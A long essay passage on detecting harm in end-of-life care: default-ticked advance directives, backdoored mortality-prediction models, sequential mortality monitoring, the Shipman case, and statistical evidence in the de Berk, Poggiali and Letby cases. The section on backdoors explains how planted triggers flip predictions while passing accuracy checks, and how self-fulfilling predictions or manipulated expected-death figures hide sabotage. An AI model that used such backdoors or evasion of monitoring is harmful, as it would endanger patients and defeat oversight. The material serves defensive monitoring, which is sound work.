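These conversations often lead to an advance directive, a legal form that records which treatments a person would want. In *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals*, Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013) gave 132 people with incurable chest diseases one of three versions of this form. The versions had comfort care already ticked, life-extending care already ticked, or nothing ticked. Patients could cross out the ticked answer and choose another.

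*Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days* (2020) repeated the test with a larger group of seriously ill patients. These are the shares who chose comfort care, among those who returned a completed form:

| Answer already ticked | 2013 trial | 2020 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort care | 77% | 63.5% |
| None | 61% | 49.5% |
| Life-extending care | 43% | 37.5% |

*Structuring healthcare advance directives* found the same pattern among Chinese cancer patients. When the form had comfort care already ticked, 32.6% chose it, compared with 16.3% when a comparable form did not.

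In the 2013 trial, a researcher later telephoned the patients, explained the trick and offered them the chance to change their answers. Two of the 95 reconsidered, but neither changed a treatment choice. Halpern and colleagues took this as a sign that many people have no deep-seated preference and develop one while filling in the form.

Someone who changed the default answer to comfort care in the software that produces these forms could shift many patients' choices without forging anything. If an investigator phoned the patients afterwards, most would probably stand by what they had signed. Still, the 2020 trial found no difference between the groups in days spent out of hospital, admissions or place of death, so a changed default may alter the paperwork more than the care. But a directive matters most once a patient can no longer speak, and many patients may not have reached that point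 during the follow-up of about 18 months.

### Backdoors in models that predict death

Two teams have planted backdoors in models that predict whether an intensive-care patient will die in hospital. *BadCLM* (Lyu, Bi and colleagues, 2024) backdoored four language models that read clinical notes. When a patient's notes contained a chosen feature, the models gave the planted answer about 90% of the time. For other patients, each model's AUC stayed within 0.03 of the clean version's. In a further test on one model, the backdoor worked equally well for changing predictions from death to survival and from survival to death.

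Joe, Park and colleagues (2022) got similar results with four kinds of model that use measurements such as blood pressure. They scored the models on a scale from 0 to 1 that suits uncommon outcomes like death. The backdoor lowered the score by as much as 0.45 for patients whose records had the chosen feature, but by only about 0.01 on average for everyone else, so an ordinary accuracy check would have missed the backdoor.

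Both teams used old records from one Boston hospital, not a system in use. They worried mainly about false predictions of survival, which could delay urgent care. That error becomes obvious when the patient dies, but doctors can discover a false prediction of death only if they keep treating the patient.

Suppose a model flags 1,000 patients a year as likely to die, and 700 of them do. A backdoor makes it flag 20 more who would have lived with treatment. If doctors continue to treat those 20, the share of flagged patients who die drops from 70% to 68.6%, a small clue that something is wrong. If doctors stop treatment and all 20 die, the share rises to 70.6%, and the sabotaged model looks slightly more accurate than the original.

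### Measuring whether a model increases withdrawal

The most direct test is to show the score to some clinicians and not to others. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomised trial, in which researchers randomly assign groups of clinicians to work with or without the model and then compare their patients' outcomes. If a hospital intends to give everyone the software eventually, a staggered start like the one in Penn's clinics is a practical alternative.

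To measure whether displaying a score leads doctors to withdraw treatment more often, the software should calculate a score for every patient but display it to only half of the teams, so that analysts can compare patients with the same predicted risk. If each half has 1,000 flagged patients, and doctors withdraw treatment from 240 of those whose scores they can see and 180 of those whose scores they can't, displaying the score has led to about 60 extra withdrawals. Somebody still has to review them, since the score may have led doctors to ask about patients' wishes they would otherwise have overlooked.

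Comparing deaths takes many more patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the death rate from 35% to 37%, a trial would need roughly 9,000 people in each group, and more if it randomised whole clinics. The same difficulty affects any attempt to find excess deaths in hospital statistics.

Trials have other weaknesses. In Penn's trial, the habit spread, and conversations also became more common with patients whom the model had not flagged. A backdoor that affected 20 patients would not show up in the averages. An insider could also alter the model the day after the trial ended. A hospital could reduce that risk by permanently hiding the score from a small, randomly chosen group of teams, if its ethics committee agreed that those teams' patients would not lose out.

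Keeping better records would be easier. Each time staff withdraw life support, they could note the reason (the patient's wishes, organ failure or expected brain damage), the score on display and the time. The Pittsburgh registry recorded how patients died as events happened, so Elmer and colleagues could later separate the uncertain deaths from the rest. Their expert reviews took 1,032 hours, or about 43 minutes per case, so a hospital could do the same for a sample. The recorded reason is the least reliable entry, because a doctor who writes "poor prognosis" may only be repeating the score.

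Waiting before withdrawing treatment gives doctors time to discover that a prediction was wrong. *Fever management with or without a temperature control device*, the protocol for a cardiac-arrest trial, forbids doctors to withdraw treatment on the basis of an expected poor outcome before a formal assessment at 72 hours. It makes exceptions for patients with an advance directive or irreversible organ failure, among others. The hospital in *Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* observed most patients for at least seven days. It also followed patients who stayed on treatment despite poor test results, and none of them made an unexpected late recovery.

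Waiting can leave patients alive in a condition that some people would refuse to live in. In Goetze's German study, 25 of the 101 patients were alive after a year but heavily dependent on others. A waiting period is also of little use in advanced cancer, where patients decline over months and there is no single moment to wait for.

A second opinion from someone who hasn't seen the score could protect an individual patient, which a trial can't do. In the fever trial, an outside physician who doesn't know which treatment the patient received gives a prognosis but makes no recommendation about withdrawal. A hospital could similarly hide the model's score from the second doctor. Parikh's experiment suggests why this matters, since doctors moved toward the algorithm's estimate after seeing it. The second doctor should preferably work elsewhere, because Elmer's experts from the treating hospital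 gave lower estimates than the outsiders did.

However, experts often disagree, and in almost half of Elmer's cases their estimates fell on different sides of the 1% line. One disagreement with a model would therefore be weak evidence of tampering, but if outside doctors repeatedly gave better odds than the model for the same kind of patient, the hospital would have good reason to investigate the model.

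## Harold Shipman: looking for a killer in death statistics

Expert review of individual deaths, as Elmer's team did for cardiac-arrest patients, takes too long for a hospital to do it for every patient who dies. Counting deaths is much quicker, and the case of Harold Shipman is the best-studied test of whether it can expose a killer. Shipman, a family doctor in the north of England, murdered about 250 people in his care while nobody was tracking how many of his patients died. Statisticians later used the figures to work out when a routine check would have raised an alarm, and how many innocent doctors would also have set it off.

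### A doctor who certified his victims' deaths

Shipman killed mostly older women, usually with an injection of diamorphine (medical heroin) and often in their own homes. He then signed the death certificate himself and changed the patient's notes to suggest poor health. The Shipman Inquiry, led by the judge Janet Smith, concluded in its first report that he had killed at least 215 patients over 24 years. According to The National Archives, the inquiry's final estimate was that he killed about 250 patients between 1971 and 1998, and it could positively identify 218 of them.

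Cremation required a second doctor's signature, but Shipman's colleagues kept providing it. In March 1998 Linda Reynolds, a family doctor at another practice, told the coroner she was worried about how many of Shipman's patients were dying and how many cremation forms he needed for elderly women. The police found too little evidence and closed the case within weeks, and Shipman killed three more people after that.

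A forged will that left Shipman £386,000 from a patient, Kathleen Grundy, finally exposed him. Grundy's daughter, a solicitor, doubted that the will was genuine. The police exhumed Grundy's body and found diamorphine. Shipman pointed to notes in which he had described her as an addict, but his computer showed that he had written them after her death. A jury convicted him of 15 murders in January 2000. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (2022) recounts that other doctors had been concerned about his death rate earlier, but that he was prosecuted only after there was evidence of altered wills.

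### The sequential test

The number of patients who die under one doctor varies by chance from year to year. Anyone who checks the figures every year and reacts to each bad one will eventually suspect every doctor. Inspectors in arms factories faced a similar problem in the Second World War, when they had to decide from repeated samples whether a production line had gone wrong. Statisticians later adapted the factories' methods to medicine.

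The sequential probability ratio test keeps a running score that compares two explanations. Under one, patients are dying at the normal rate. Under the other, they are dying at R times that rate. If O is the number of deaths in a period and E is the number expected, then:

score = O ln R − (R − 1)E

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The formula comes from the Poisson distribution, which describes how often independent events happen by chance. The probability of O deaths at the raised rate, divided by their probability at the normal rate, is R^O × e^(−(R − 1)E). The logarithm of this ratio is the score, and scores from successive years can be added together. Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, use the same expression to look for harm from vaccines and drugs.

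The alarm level depends on the error rates the investigator will tolerate. *More on the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (Lauritzen, 2004) gives it as approximately ln((1 − β)/α), where α is the chance of a false alarm and β is the chance of missing a real problem. If both are 1%, the level is ln 99, or about 4.6. At that level, the figures are 99 times as likely under the raised rate as under the normal one.

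Suppose a doctor would normally have 20 deaths a year, and the test looks for a doubled rate, so R is 2. If 32 patients die, the year's score is 32 × 0.693 − 20, or about 2.2. A second year like it brings the total to 4.4, just short of the alarm level, and the alarm sounds in the third year. Other numbers of deaths give very different results:

| Deaths each year (20 expected) | Score added each year | Alarm sounds |
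|---|---|---|
| 20 | −6.1 | Never |
| 28 | −0.6 | Never |
| 32 | 2.2 | Third year |
| 40 | 7.7 | First year |

A doctor who murdered eight people every year would never trigger this test, because 28 deaths a year fit the normal rate slightly better than double that rate. Setting R at 1.5 would catch that doctor in the fourth year. But the score would also rise slowly for a doctor with 25 deaths a year, who may just have older patients.

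Negative scores can also delay the alarm. If the doctor has three normal years and then starts killing 20 people a year, the total has fallen to about −18 before the killing starts, and the alarm does not sound until the third year of killing. Most medical versions therefore use a cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which never lets the total drop below zero. *Debate*, an article on monitoring surgeons, explains that a CUSUM can then detect a deterioration quickly even after a run of good results. In the example, the alarm would sound in the first year of killing. However, the 1% error rate no longer holds, because a chart that keeps restarting will eventually sound the alarm for any doctor.

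### When an alarm would have sounded

Professor Richard Baker, who later audited Gosport, counted the death certificates Shipman had signed for people who died at home or in his surgery. He compared them with the number expected based on other local doctors. By 1998, the excess among patients aged 65 or over was 175 women and 49 men, according to *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004). The Inquiry examined the deaths separately and a year later confirmed almost exactly that number of victims in the same age group.

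A version of the sequential test could in theory have detected Shipman at the end of 1985, nearly 13 years before his arrest. The 65th of his 260 confirmed or probable victims died in January 1986, so most of the killings were still to come.

In *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003) found that monitoring could have raised an alarm about Shipman as early as 1985 or as late as 1997, only a year before his arrest, depending on the data source and the comparison group. The killer and the test were the same in both cases, so the twelve-year gap shows designers of such systems how much these choices matter. Shipman usually killed patients in their homes, so deaths at home were a good thing to count, but an investigator in 1985 would not have known that.

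Nobody could have run the test at the time, because death rates for individual family doctors were not available. Researchers later calculated them by linking several official databases, but the usable records went back only to 1993.

### Innocent doctors with high death rates

The Inquiry asked a team at Imperial College London to try the method on other doctors. *Following Shipman* (Aylin, Best and colleagues, 2003) charted patient deaths for 1,009 family doctors in five English health authorities from 1993 to 1999. At one setting, 33 doctors, including Shipman, crossed the alarm line, and at a stricter setting, 12 did. Shipman was not the most extreme of them, although he murdered more than 140 people in those years.

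England and Wales had about 27,000 family doctors. At the same rates, a national system would have flagged roughly 860 innocent doctors at the looser setting and 290 at the stricter one. Aylin and colleagues estimated a false-alarm rate of 5% at the looser setting, even though 32 of the 33 alarms probably had innocent explanations. Both figures can be right because, in statistics, an alarm is false only if the death rate was not really raised. Many of the flagged doctors probably did have more deaths than their colleagues, for reasons unrelated to their care.

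*An investigation into GPs with high patient mortality rates* (Billett, Kendall and Old, 2005) looked into five of the 11 other doctors flagged at the stricter setting. In the year each doctor's chart crossed the line, death rates among their patients, adjusted for age and sex, were 45% to 139% above the local average, or 16 to 29 extra deaths per doctor. Shipman had about ten extra deaths a year in the early 1990s and nearly 40 in 1998, according to Thomas's *Could maths have caught Shipman?* So for several years, an innocent doctor with many nursing-home patients could easily have looked worse than Shipman.

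Nursing homes were the most likely explanation. About 37% of deaths among the five doctors' patients occurred in nursing homes or private hospitals, compared with 22% across the county, and the doctor with the most such deaths also had the highest death rate. Two experienced doctors read the notes of 153 patients and found no evidence of poor care. In 39 of those cases, however, neither would have been confident enough to sign the death certificate, mainly because the notes contained so little. The review took a lot of time and money, and it covered only one year per doctor.

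Billett and colleagues were also uneasy about their conclusion because care in nursing homes can be poor. The fact that patients were in a nursing home explains a high death rate but doesn't show that the rate was acceptable. Staff at Gosport could have given much the same explanation for the deaths there.

Linking deaths to individual doctors has since become harder in British general practice, because from 2004 patients registered with a practice instead of a doctor. A practice with 5,400 patients might expect about 59 deaths a year. If one of its doctors murdered ten people annually, the total would rise to 69, and a test designed to detect exactly that increase would raise an alarm in the sixth year, after almost 60 murders. A doctor who changed jobs every few years, as Cullen did, might never trigger it.

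### Expected deaths and risk adjustment

The test depends on E, the expected number of deaths. Risk adjustment bases that number on how ill the patients were, so that a cancer ward does not look more dangerous than a maternity ward. The Imperial team could adjust only for age, in three broad bands, and death rates still varied more than 30-fold between doctors. They allowed for the missing information by widening the range that counted as normal, which protects innocent doctors but makes a killer harder to detect.

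Hospitals know more about their patients and can adjust for each one separately. In the version that *Debate* describes, a patient with a predicted risk of death p adds ln(R/(1 − p + Rp)) to the score by dying, and ln(1/(1 − p + Rp)) by surviving, which is a negative number. R here is the suspected increase in the odds of death. With R at 2:

| Predicted risk of death | Score if the patient dies | Score if the patient survives |
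|---|---|---|
| 2% | +0.67 | −0.02 |
| 80% | +0.11 | −0.59 |

Seven deaths in a row among the low-risk patients would set off an alarm at 4.6. Among the high-risk patients it would take 44.

This creates a danger when a hospital monitors software that predicts death. Suppose an insider raises a group's predicted risk from 20% to 60%, and doctors then stop treating some of those patients. If the hospital calculates expected deaths from the same predictions, it will expect three times as many in that group, and the group's results will look good despite the extra deaths. The expected number has to come from a separate model that the suspect cannot change, based on measurements taken before anyone saw the score. That model should also ignore decisions to limit care, because otherwise each wrongful switch to comfort care would make the patient's death look more expected.

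### Watching thousands of charts at once

*Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) describes a system at the Care Quality Commission, England's health-care regulator, that could track about 1,200 groups of patients at each of 160 hospital trusts. Tracking them all would take nearly 200,000 charts. If 1% of those charts gave a false alarm, staff would have about 2,000 to investigate.

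The usual remedy is to control the false discovery rate, the share of alarms that are false, rather than try to prevent every false alarm. The team found it could keep this share below 10% by reacting only to results with about a one-in-a-thousand probability of arising by chance. The system produced about 30 alerts a quarter. Of 85 alerts from all sources in the year to July 2008, staff pursued 42 with the hospital concerned and attributed the rest to problems such as how hospitals recorded their data.

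In 2009–10, about 30% of the alerts the Commission handled led a hospital to adopt an improvement plan. The best-known success was only partial. Mid Staffordshire, a trust in central England, began triggering alerts for several kinds of patient in mid-2007, but its managers repeatedly blamed the way they coded their records, and a full investigation did not start until March 2008. The investigation found sustained excess mortality, particularly among emergency patients. A vendor whose model triggered an alarm could offer a similar excuse, and few people outside the company could check it.

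### A chart for each version of a model

To apply this method to clinical AI, a hospital would keep a chart for each model version instead of each doctor. It would record the version, the alert threshold and any standing instructions with every prediction. An unusual death rate could then lead investigators to a particular update and whoever approved it.

Vaccine monitoring already works roughly like this. In the American programme that Kulldorff and Silva describe, researchers receive health records every week and compare the number of harmful events after a vaccine with the number expected. Their version of the test does not require guessing R beforehand, because it uses the increase that best fits the data. They recommend waiting for at least three to six events before raising an alarm. This usually speeds up detection, because the alarm level can then be lower.

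Their calculations also show how much faster evidence can accumulate when hospitals share a product. With a 5% chance of a false alarm, detecting a 50% increase in harm takes an average of about 30 expected events, and detecting a doubling takes about nine. One hospital that expects 20 deaths a year in some group would need 18 months to reach 30. Fifty such hospitals using the same version would reach 30 in 11 days, though a harmful version would also be affecting patients in all 50.

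Regulators can compare a hospital's death rate with its own past or with other hospitals. At Gosport, the ward's own past was not a useful baseline, but other hospitals might have provided a contrast. If a vendor sent a harmful update to every customer on the same night, death rates would rise at all the hospitals together and none would stand out. Only a comparison with the past would reveal the change, and a bad flu season could produce the same pattern.

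Staggered release avoids this problem. The vendor first gives the new version to some of the hospitals, and the rest keep the old one for, say, three months. The early group should be chosen at random, because hospitals that volunteer for updates may differ from the rest. Suppose doctors at all the hospitals withdraw treatment from 18% of high-risk patients before the release, and the figure then rises to 22% in the early group and 19% in the others. Flu, staff shortages and new guidelines should affect both groups about equally, so the three-point difference between them probably comes from the update. Among 3,000 high-risk patients in the early group, that would be about 90 additional withdrawals.

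A change aimed at a few patients would show up only on a chart for the right patient group. Covering 50 groups at 40 hospitals for each of 20 model versions would take 40,000 charts, and that many charts would lead to the regulator's problem of false alarms.

### Why total deaths reveal little about dying patients

An insider who changed an end-of-life model would affect patients with a high expected death rate, the group in which counting deaths is least effective at detecting harm. If a model flagged 5,000 patients a year as close to death, and 1,750 of them would normally die, a hidden change that hastened 50 more deaths would raise the death rate by less than 3%. Even a test designed to detect exactly that increase would gain only about 0.7 points a year and would trigger an alarm in the seventh year, after some 300 hastened deaths. A 3% error in the expected number of deaths could hide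 the effect. If the same 50 deaths happened in a group where only 50 were expected, the alarm would sound within three months.

Time to death is a more sensitive measure than the yearly number of deaths. Imagine 200 patients with advanced disease, of whom 180 die within a year both before and after an update. The yearly total would not change, but if 40 died in the first month instead of the usual 20, a test on first-month deaths would score 7.7 and trigger an alarm at once. *Monitoring time to event in registry data using CUSUMs* describes a chart that uses the timing of every death. The score rises when a patient dies and falls gradually while patients stay alive, so nobody has to choose a cut-off such as one month. The chart's alarm level is harder to set than one for a simple count.

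Decisions about care change before deaths do, and there are more of them. Suppose that of 1,000 flagged patients, 300 normally have a do-not-resuscitate order and 350 die. After an update, 345 have the order and 360 die. Chance could easily produce the ten extra deaths but would rarely produce the 45 extra orders. A hospital should therefore chart changes in code status (the recorded decision on resuscitation or intubation), withdrawals of treatment, and the time between an alert and either decision.

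A rise in these measures can also be good news if more patients are refusing treatment they never wanted. An alarm about code status should lead someone to ask patients or families what they understood and agreed to, ideally while the patient is still alive. The alarm can't show that anyone has done wrong, and treating statistical alarms as proof of guilt has already helped send innocent nurses to prison.

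### Medical examiners, mortality alerts and AI monitoring today

England now checks individual deaths much more carefully than it did in Shipman's time. According to the Health Foundation, a British charity, the Inquiry wanted two forms for each death, an official record of the circumstances and a form from a doctor who knew the patient. A different reform took effect more than twenty years later. Since September 2024, a senior doctor called a medical examiner has had to review every death in England and Wales that a coroner does not investigate. The examiner, who must be independent of the patient's care, looks at the records and gives the family a chance to raise concerns.

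A medical examiner would probably have made Shipman's crimes much harder, since relatives could have said that the patient had seemed well that morning. With manipulated software, however, the patient really was ill, the certificate gives the correct disease, and the doctor who stopped treatment believed the prediction. An examiner who reads one record at a time therefore has little reason to question a risk score, although examiners could help by noting when a prediction had influenced a decision to stop treatment.

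*Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* describes Imperial College's system, which since 2007 has produced monthly alerts on 122 diagnoses and procedures at general hospital trusts in England. The system groups patients by hospital and condition, so an AI update that slightly raised mortality across many conditions at every trust could go unnoticed.

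Monitoring of clinical AI already in use is less developed. American and European guidance concentrates on accuracy, which a self-fulfilling prediction can improve. ECRI's error-reporting network depends on someone recognising an error. No public programme is known to track deaths, code status or withdrawal of care by model version. Hospitals already hold much of the necessary data, but a single hospital would often have too few cases to distinguish the effect of a bad update from chance. The vendor could combine data from all its customers, as Practice Fusion did to measure how well its opioid alert was working, but an outside body would need the same data to check the vendor.

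## Lucia de Berk, Daniela Poggiali and Lucy Letby: when death statistics accuse a person

Lucia de Berk, a Dutch nurse, spent more than six years in prison for murders that never happened, partly because of a badly calculated probability. Daniela Poggiali, an Italian nurse, faced similar statistical evidence before the courts cleared her. Lucy Letby, an English nurse, is serving a life sentence for murdering babies, and dozens of scientists dispute the case against her. If deaths rose after a change to a hospital's software, investigators could wrongly accuse an engineer on similar evidence.

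### How a Dutch court heard odds of 1 in 342 million

In September 2001 a five-month-old baby died unexpectedly at the Juliana Children's Hospital in The Hague. Doctors first thought the death was natural, but the hospital reclassified it within a day because colleagues had noticed that Lucia de Berk was often present at emergencies. Investigators then searched for other suspicious deaths and resuscitations there and at other hospitals where she had worked. In 2003 a court sentenced her to life in prison for four murders and three attempted murders. The next year an appeal court raised the number of murders to seven.

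Henk Elffers, a statistician, testified about how often these incidents had occurred on de Berk's shifts. The last column below gives the probability that she would have been present at least that often if incidents fell on shifts at random:

| Ward | All shifts | Her shifts | Incidents | Incidents on her shifts | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juliana Children's Hospital | 1,029 | 142 | 8 | 8 | 1 in 9 million |
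| Red Cross Hospital, ward 41 | 336 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 in 67 |
| Red Cross Hospital, ward 42 | 339 | 58 | 14 | 5 | 1 in 14 |

For the children's hospital, the chance that the first incident fell on one of her shifts was 142/1,029. The chance that the second did too was 141/1,028, and so on for all eight incidents. Elffers multiplied these chances together, then multiplied the result by the number of nurses on the ward, since any of them could have had such bad luck. He then multiplied the figures for the three wards together and told the court that the odds of a coincidence were 1 in 342 million.

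### What was wrong with the number

The worst problem was the data. Nobody had defined an "incident" before suspicion fell on de Berk, so an event could count as suspicious because she was there and then be used as evidence against her. Later checks found emergencies that the hospital had not reported, and others that it had attributed to her on days when she was away. She had also worked three shifts on ward 41 rather than one, which changes the 1 in 67 figure to about 1 in 23. Her ward at the children's hospital had seven deaths in the three years before she arrived and six in the three years she worked there, although a serial killer would normally be expected to increase the number of deaths.

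Multiplying the three probabilities was also a mistake. Each is a p-value, the chance of a result at least that extreme if nothing unusual is going on. An ordinary nurse might have a p-value of about a half on every ward. If she worked on 20 wards, multiplying them would give odds of about 1 in a million, and she would look guilty simply for changing jobs. A standard correction, Fisher's method, takes the product *q* of three p-values and calculates:

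combined p-value = q × (1 − ln q + (ln q)² ÷ 2)

With q at 1 in 342 million, the probability is about 1 in 1.6 million. That is more than 200 times the figure the court heard, even before any corrections to the data.

Elffers's method also treated all nurses and shifts as interchangeable, but some nurses look after sicker patients, work more nights or call for help sooner. The statisticians Richard Gill and Piet Groeneboom allowed for such differences and estimated that about 1 nurse in 25 could experience a run of incidents like de Berk's. Another estimate, circulating by 2007, was 1 in 48. These figures depend on how much nurses differ, which is hard to measure, but either would mean that thousands of innocent nurses could have such a run in a country the size of the Netherlands.

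### De Berk's exoneration

Besides the statistics, prosecutors used de Berk's diary, in which she mentioned a "compulsion" (she said this meant reading tarot cards for patients), and a high level of digoxin, a heart drug, in the dead baby's blood. The appeal court accepted that once two murders were proven, weaker evidence was enough for the others. An error in either of those two findings could therefore undermine the rest.

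The digoxin evidence was unreliable. Heart cells release the drug after death, so blood taken at an autopsy can contain far more of it than the patient's blood did in life. This sample came from a piece of gauze left in the body after two autopsies, and the original test could not distinguish digoxin from similar substances that babies produce naturally. A laboratory in Strasbourg that could tell them apart found too little digoxin to indicate poisoning.

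The Dutch Supreme Court reopened the case in October 2008. Witnesses at the new hearing said that the deaths at the children's hospital were natural, that poor treatment or wrong diagnoses had contributed to some of them, and that the nurses had acted quickly in several emergencies. Prosecutors asked for an acquittal, and the court granted it on April 14, 2010.

### The prosecutor's fallacy

A p-value is the probability of the evidence if the person is innocent. Treating even a correct p-value as the probability that the person is innocent is a mistake called the prosecutor's fallacy. The two probabilities differ greatly when the crime is rare and there are many possible suspects.

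Suppose a country has 200,000 nurses, two of whom are murdering patients. Both killers have a striking pattern of deaths on their shifts, and so does 1 in 10,000 innocent nurses, or about 20 people. If investigators pick one of these 22 nurses with no other evidence, the chance that they have found a killer is about 9%, so a prosecutor who told the jury that the chance of innocence was 1 in 10,000 would be badly wrong.

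Bayes' rule gives the same answer in a form that allows for further evidence:

odds of guilt afterwards = odds of guilt before × (chance of the evidence if guilty ÷ chance of the evidence if innocent)

The odds that the nurse is a killer start at about 1 to 100,000. The pattern is 10,000 times as likely with a killer as with an innocent nurse, so the odds become 1 to 10. If the drug-cabinet logs then contain something 100 times as likely with a killer, the odds become 10 to 1, a probability of 91%. But the second step is valid only if the new evidence is independent of the first. Someone who reads the logs as sinister because they already suspect the nurse is partly counting the same suspicion twice.

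The answer depends heavily on how rare the pattern is among innocent nurses:

| Innocent nurses with the pattern | Expected number in this country | Chance that a nurse with the pattern is a killer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 25 | 8,000 | 0.02% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20 | 9% |
| 1 in 1.6 million | 0.1 | 94% |
| 1 in 342 million | 0.0006 | 99.97% |

In de Berk's case, the fallacy probably did less damage than the way investigators collected the incidents. If the figure of 1 in 342 million had been right, it would have been very strong evidence. It was wrong mainly because of how the data were collected, which no formula can correct.

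### Poggiali and the morning shift

Daniela Poggiali worked at a hospital in Lugo, in northern Italy, where investigators linked her to 38 deaths in 2013 and 2014. They focused on Rosa Calderoni, a 78-year-old patient whose body contained a high level of potassium. High potassium can stop the heart, but the level also rises naturally after death. A court convicted Poggiali of murder in 2016, and years of appeals followed.

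Deaths did occur more often when Poggiali was working. Gill and another statistician, Julia Mortera, reanalysed the hospital's data and found that the time of day was a confounder, meaning that it was linked both to her presence and to the deaths. The ward had many terminally ill patients, and most deaths occurred in the morning, when most nurses were also on duty.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a ward has 60 deaths a year on morning shifts, 30 in the afternoon and 10 at night. A full-time nurse works 120 mornings, 60 afternoons and 20 nights. By chance alone, she can expect to be present at about 25 of the 100 deaths:

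(120 ÷ 365) × 60 + (60 ÷ 365) × 30 + (20 ÷ 365) × 10 ≈ 25

Her shifts average 0.126 deaths, compared with 0.084 on the shifts she does not work. Her presence seems to raise the death rate by 50%, although she has no effect on it. Comparing her mornings only with other mornings, and her nights only with other nights, makes the difference disappear.

An appeal court acquitted Poggiali in 2021, and Italy's highest court made the acquittal final in January 2023. Photographs of her posing beside a dead patient had damaged her reputation long before that, but they did not help establish how anyone had died.

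### The Royal Statistical Society's advice

In September 2022, the Royal Statistical Society, the professional body for British statisticians, published guidance on such investigations, *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?*, written by Gill, Mortera and others. The guidance points out that most murder investigations begin with a known murder and look for the culprit, but a hospital that suspects a member of staff may not know whether there has been a crime. Investigators therefore have to consider other causes for the deaths before they ask who was responsible.

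The Society recommends involving independent statisticians early and examining all the relevant deaths, including those that occurred when the suspect was absent. The experts who decide which deaths are suspicious should not know who was on duty. Keeping this from them is the most useful safeguard, because it prevents the circular reasoning in de Berk's case. It is difficult to arrange, since suspicion usually starts with colleagues who know who was there.

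Statistics can still be useful in court under the guidance, because a properly collected comparison can support other evidence or show that a prosecution theory is weak. But if the hospital's records are incomplete, as they were at Lugo and in The Hague, even a careful calculation will give an unreliable result.

### Lucy Letby's convictions and the continuing review

Letby worked in the neonatal unit of the Countess of Chester Hospital in north-west England. Juries convicted her of murdering seven babies and attempting to murder seven others between June 2015 and June 2016, and she is serving 15 whole-life terms. Prosecutors said she had injected babies with air, poisoned some with insulin and interfered with breathing tubes, as Melley reported. She maintains her innocence. The courts twice refused her permission to appeal in 2024, according to Hits Radio's *Lucy Letby*.

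The prosecution of Letby relied on doctors' opinions, blood tests and handwritten notes, one of which contained the words "I did this". The jury heard no figure like 1 in 342 million, but it did see a chart of staff shifts on which Letby was the only nurse present at every incident in the case. Critics object that the chart left out other deaths in the unit and that the prosecution chose which incidents to include. Dewi Evans, the lead prosecution expert, has said that he identified suspicious events without knowing who was on duty. If so, that answers part of the objection, but it does not show that his medical conclusions were right.

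Those conclusions are also in dispute. In February 2025 a panel of 14 specialists led by Shoo Lee, a Canadian expert on newborn babies, said it had found no medical evidence of murder and attributed the deaths and collapses to natural causes or poor care. The panel worked with Letby's defence, and no court has yet tested its conclusions. The juries heard months of evidence about individual babies, so the shift chart alone, whether flawed or persuasive, cannot settle whether the convictions are right.

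The Criminal Cases Review Commission, an independent body that can send a conviction back to the Court of Appeal, is reviewing Lucy Letby's case. On July 17, 2026, it directed London's Metropolitan Police to make enquiries into one aspect of the original investigation, and the police opened a formal investigation on August 21. Hits Radio's *‘One specific aspect’ of Lucy Letby convictions being looked at* reports that officers are understood to be examining an email by a key prosecution witness that differs from his evidence. IBTimes UK's *Lucy Letby Convictions Face Review Call After Expert Witness Disclosure Concerns* (2026) reports that Letby's lawyers asked in November for an urgent review over reported concerns about a prosecution expert's clinical work and alleged failures to disclose evidence. As of early December 2026, the police investigation was continuing and the convictions stood.

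### The Thirlwall Inquiry: missed warnings

In 2023 the government set up a public inquiry into the hospital, led by the judge Kathryn Thirlwall. She reported on September 15, 2026, and did not examine whether Letby was guilty. Senior managers had asked her to pause the inquiry, but she refused. HSJ's *Thirlwall* attributes to her the view that safeguarding had totally failed whether or not Letby was guilty.

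Doctors had raised the possibility of deliberate harm early on, but the hospital never started safeguarding procedures, the formal steps for protecting patients. Staff seem to have thought they needed proof, but Thirlwall said that suspicion of a colleague is enough and "does not require colleagues to be sure of guilt" (quoted in Pilling, Barlow and Payne, 2026, *‘Complete failure’ to protect babies from killer nurse Lucy Letby, inquiry finds*). She concluded that earlier action would have saved some babies. IBTimes UK's *Lucy Letby Inquiry* (2026) reports that three might have survived, and links their deaths to missed signs of insulin poisoning and to concerns raised in May 2016.

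The conclusion about lives saved assumes that someone was harming the babies, so it would lose much of its basis if a court quashed the convictions. The criticism of the hospital's procedures would still hold, because managers in 2016 could not have known whether the doctors were right.

One warning came from the hospital's own mortality data. Annemarie Lawrence, who became the risk midwife in May 2016, requested a copy of the hospital's review of newborn deaths, went through its table with a highlighter and saw that Letby had been present for most of the deaths. In her witness statement, described in the Thirlwall Inquiry's *Transcript Opening Statements 11 September 2024* (2024), she recalled that the head of risk and safety was dismissive when she reported this. This was her recollection, not a finding by the inquiry. The Health Secretary, Yvette Cooper, told Parliament in the Department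 of Health and Social Care's *Government response to the Thirlwall Inquiry* (2026) that the Care Quality Commission, the external regulator, failed to consider the data and ask the right questions.

A highlighted table is almost exactly the kind of evidence that misled investigators in The Hague, but Lawrence was still right to report it. Protecting patients requires acting quickly on weak evidence, because patients may die during a delay and a nurse can return to the ward if the suspicion proves false. Managers in Chester demanded too much evidence before they would act. Convicting someone of murder requires much stronger evidence than removing a nurse from the ward does, and the Dutch courts convicted on too little.

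### Recommendations and the government's response

Several of the Thirlwall Inquiry's 17 recommendations, in *Chapter 45*, concern the use of data. By March 31, 2027, hospital boards should be monitoring all deaths of babies and children, and staff should have an agreed route for taking worrying trends to senior managers. Every hospital with a neonatal unit should name a "lead reporter", who would enter data at least weekly into MBRRACE, the national system for tracking the deaths of mothers and babies. They would also explain the figures to clinicians and report to the board at least every six months, or at once if something needed immediate action.

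Another recommendation is a one-page protocol for managers who hear that a health-care professional may have deliberately harmed a patient. They would have to act immediately on a concern raised in good faith, whether or not they believed it. They could dismiss only concerns that were obviously irrational or malicious, and would have to record that judgement. Their first step would probably be to move the suspected person away from patients during the investigation.

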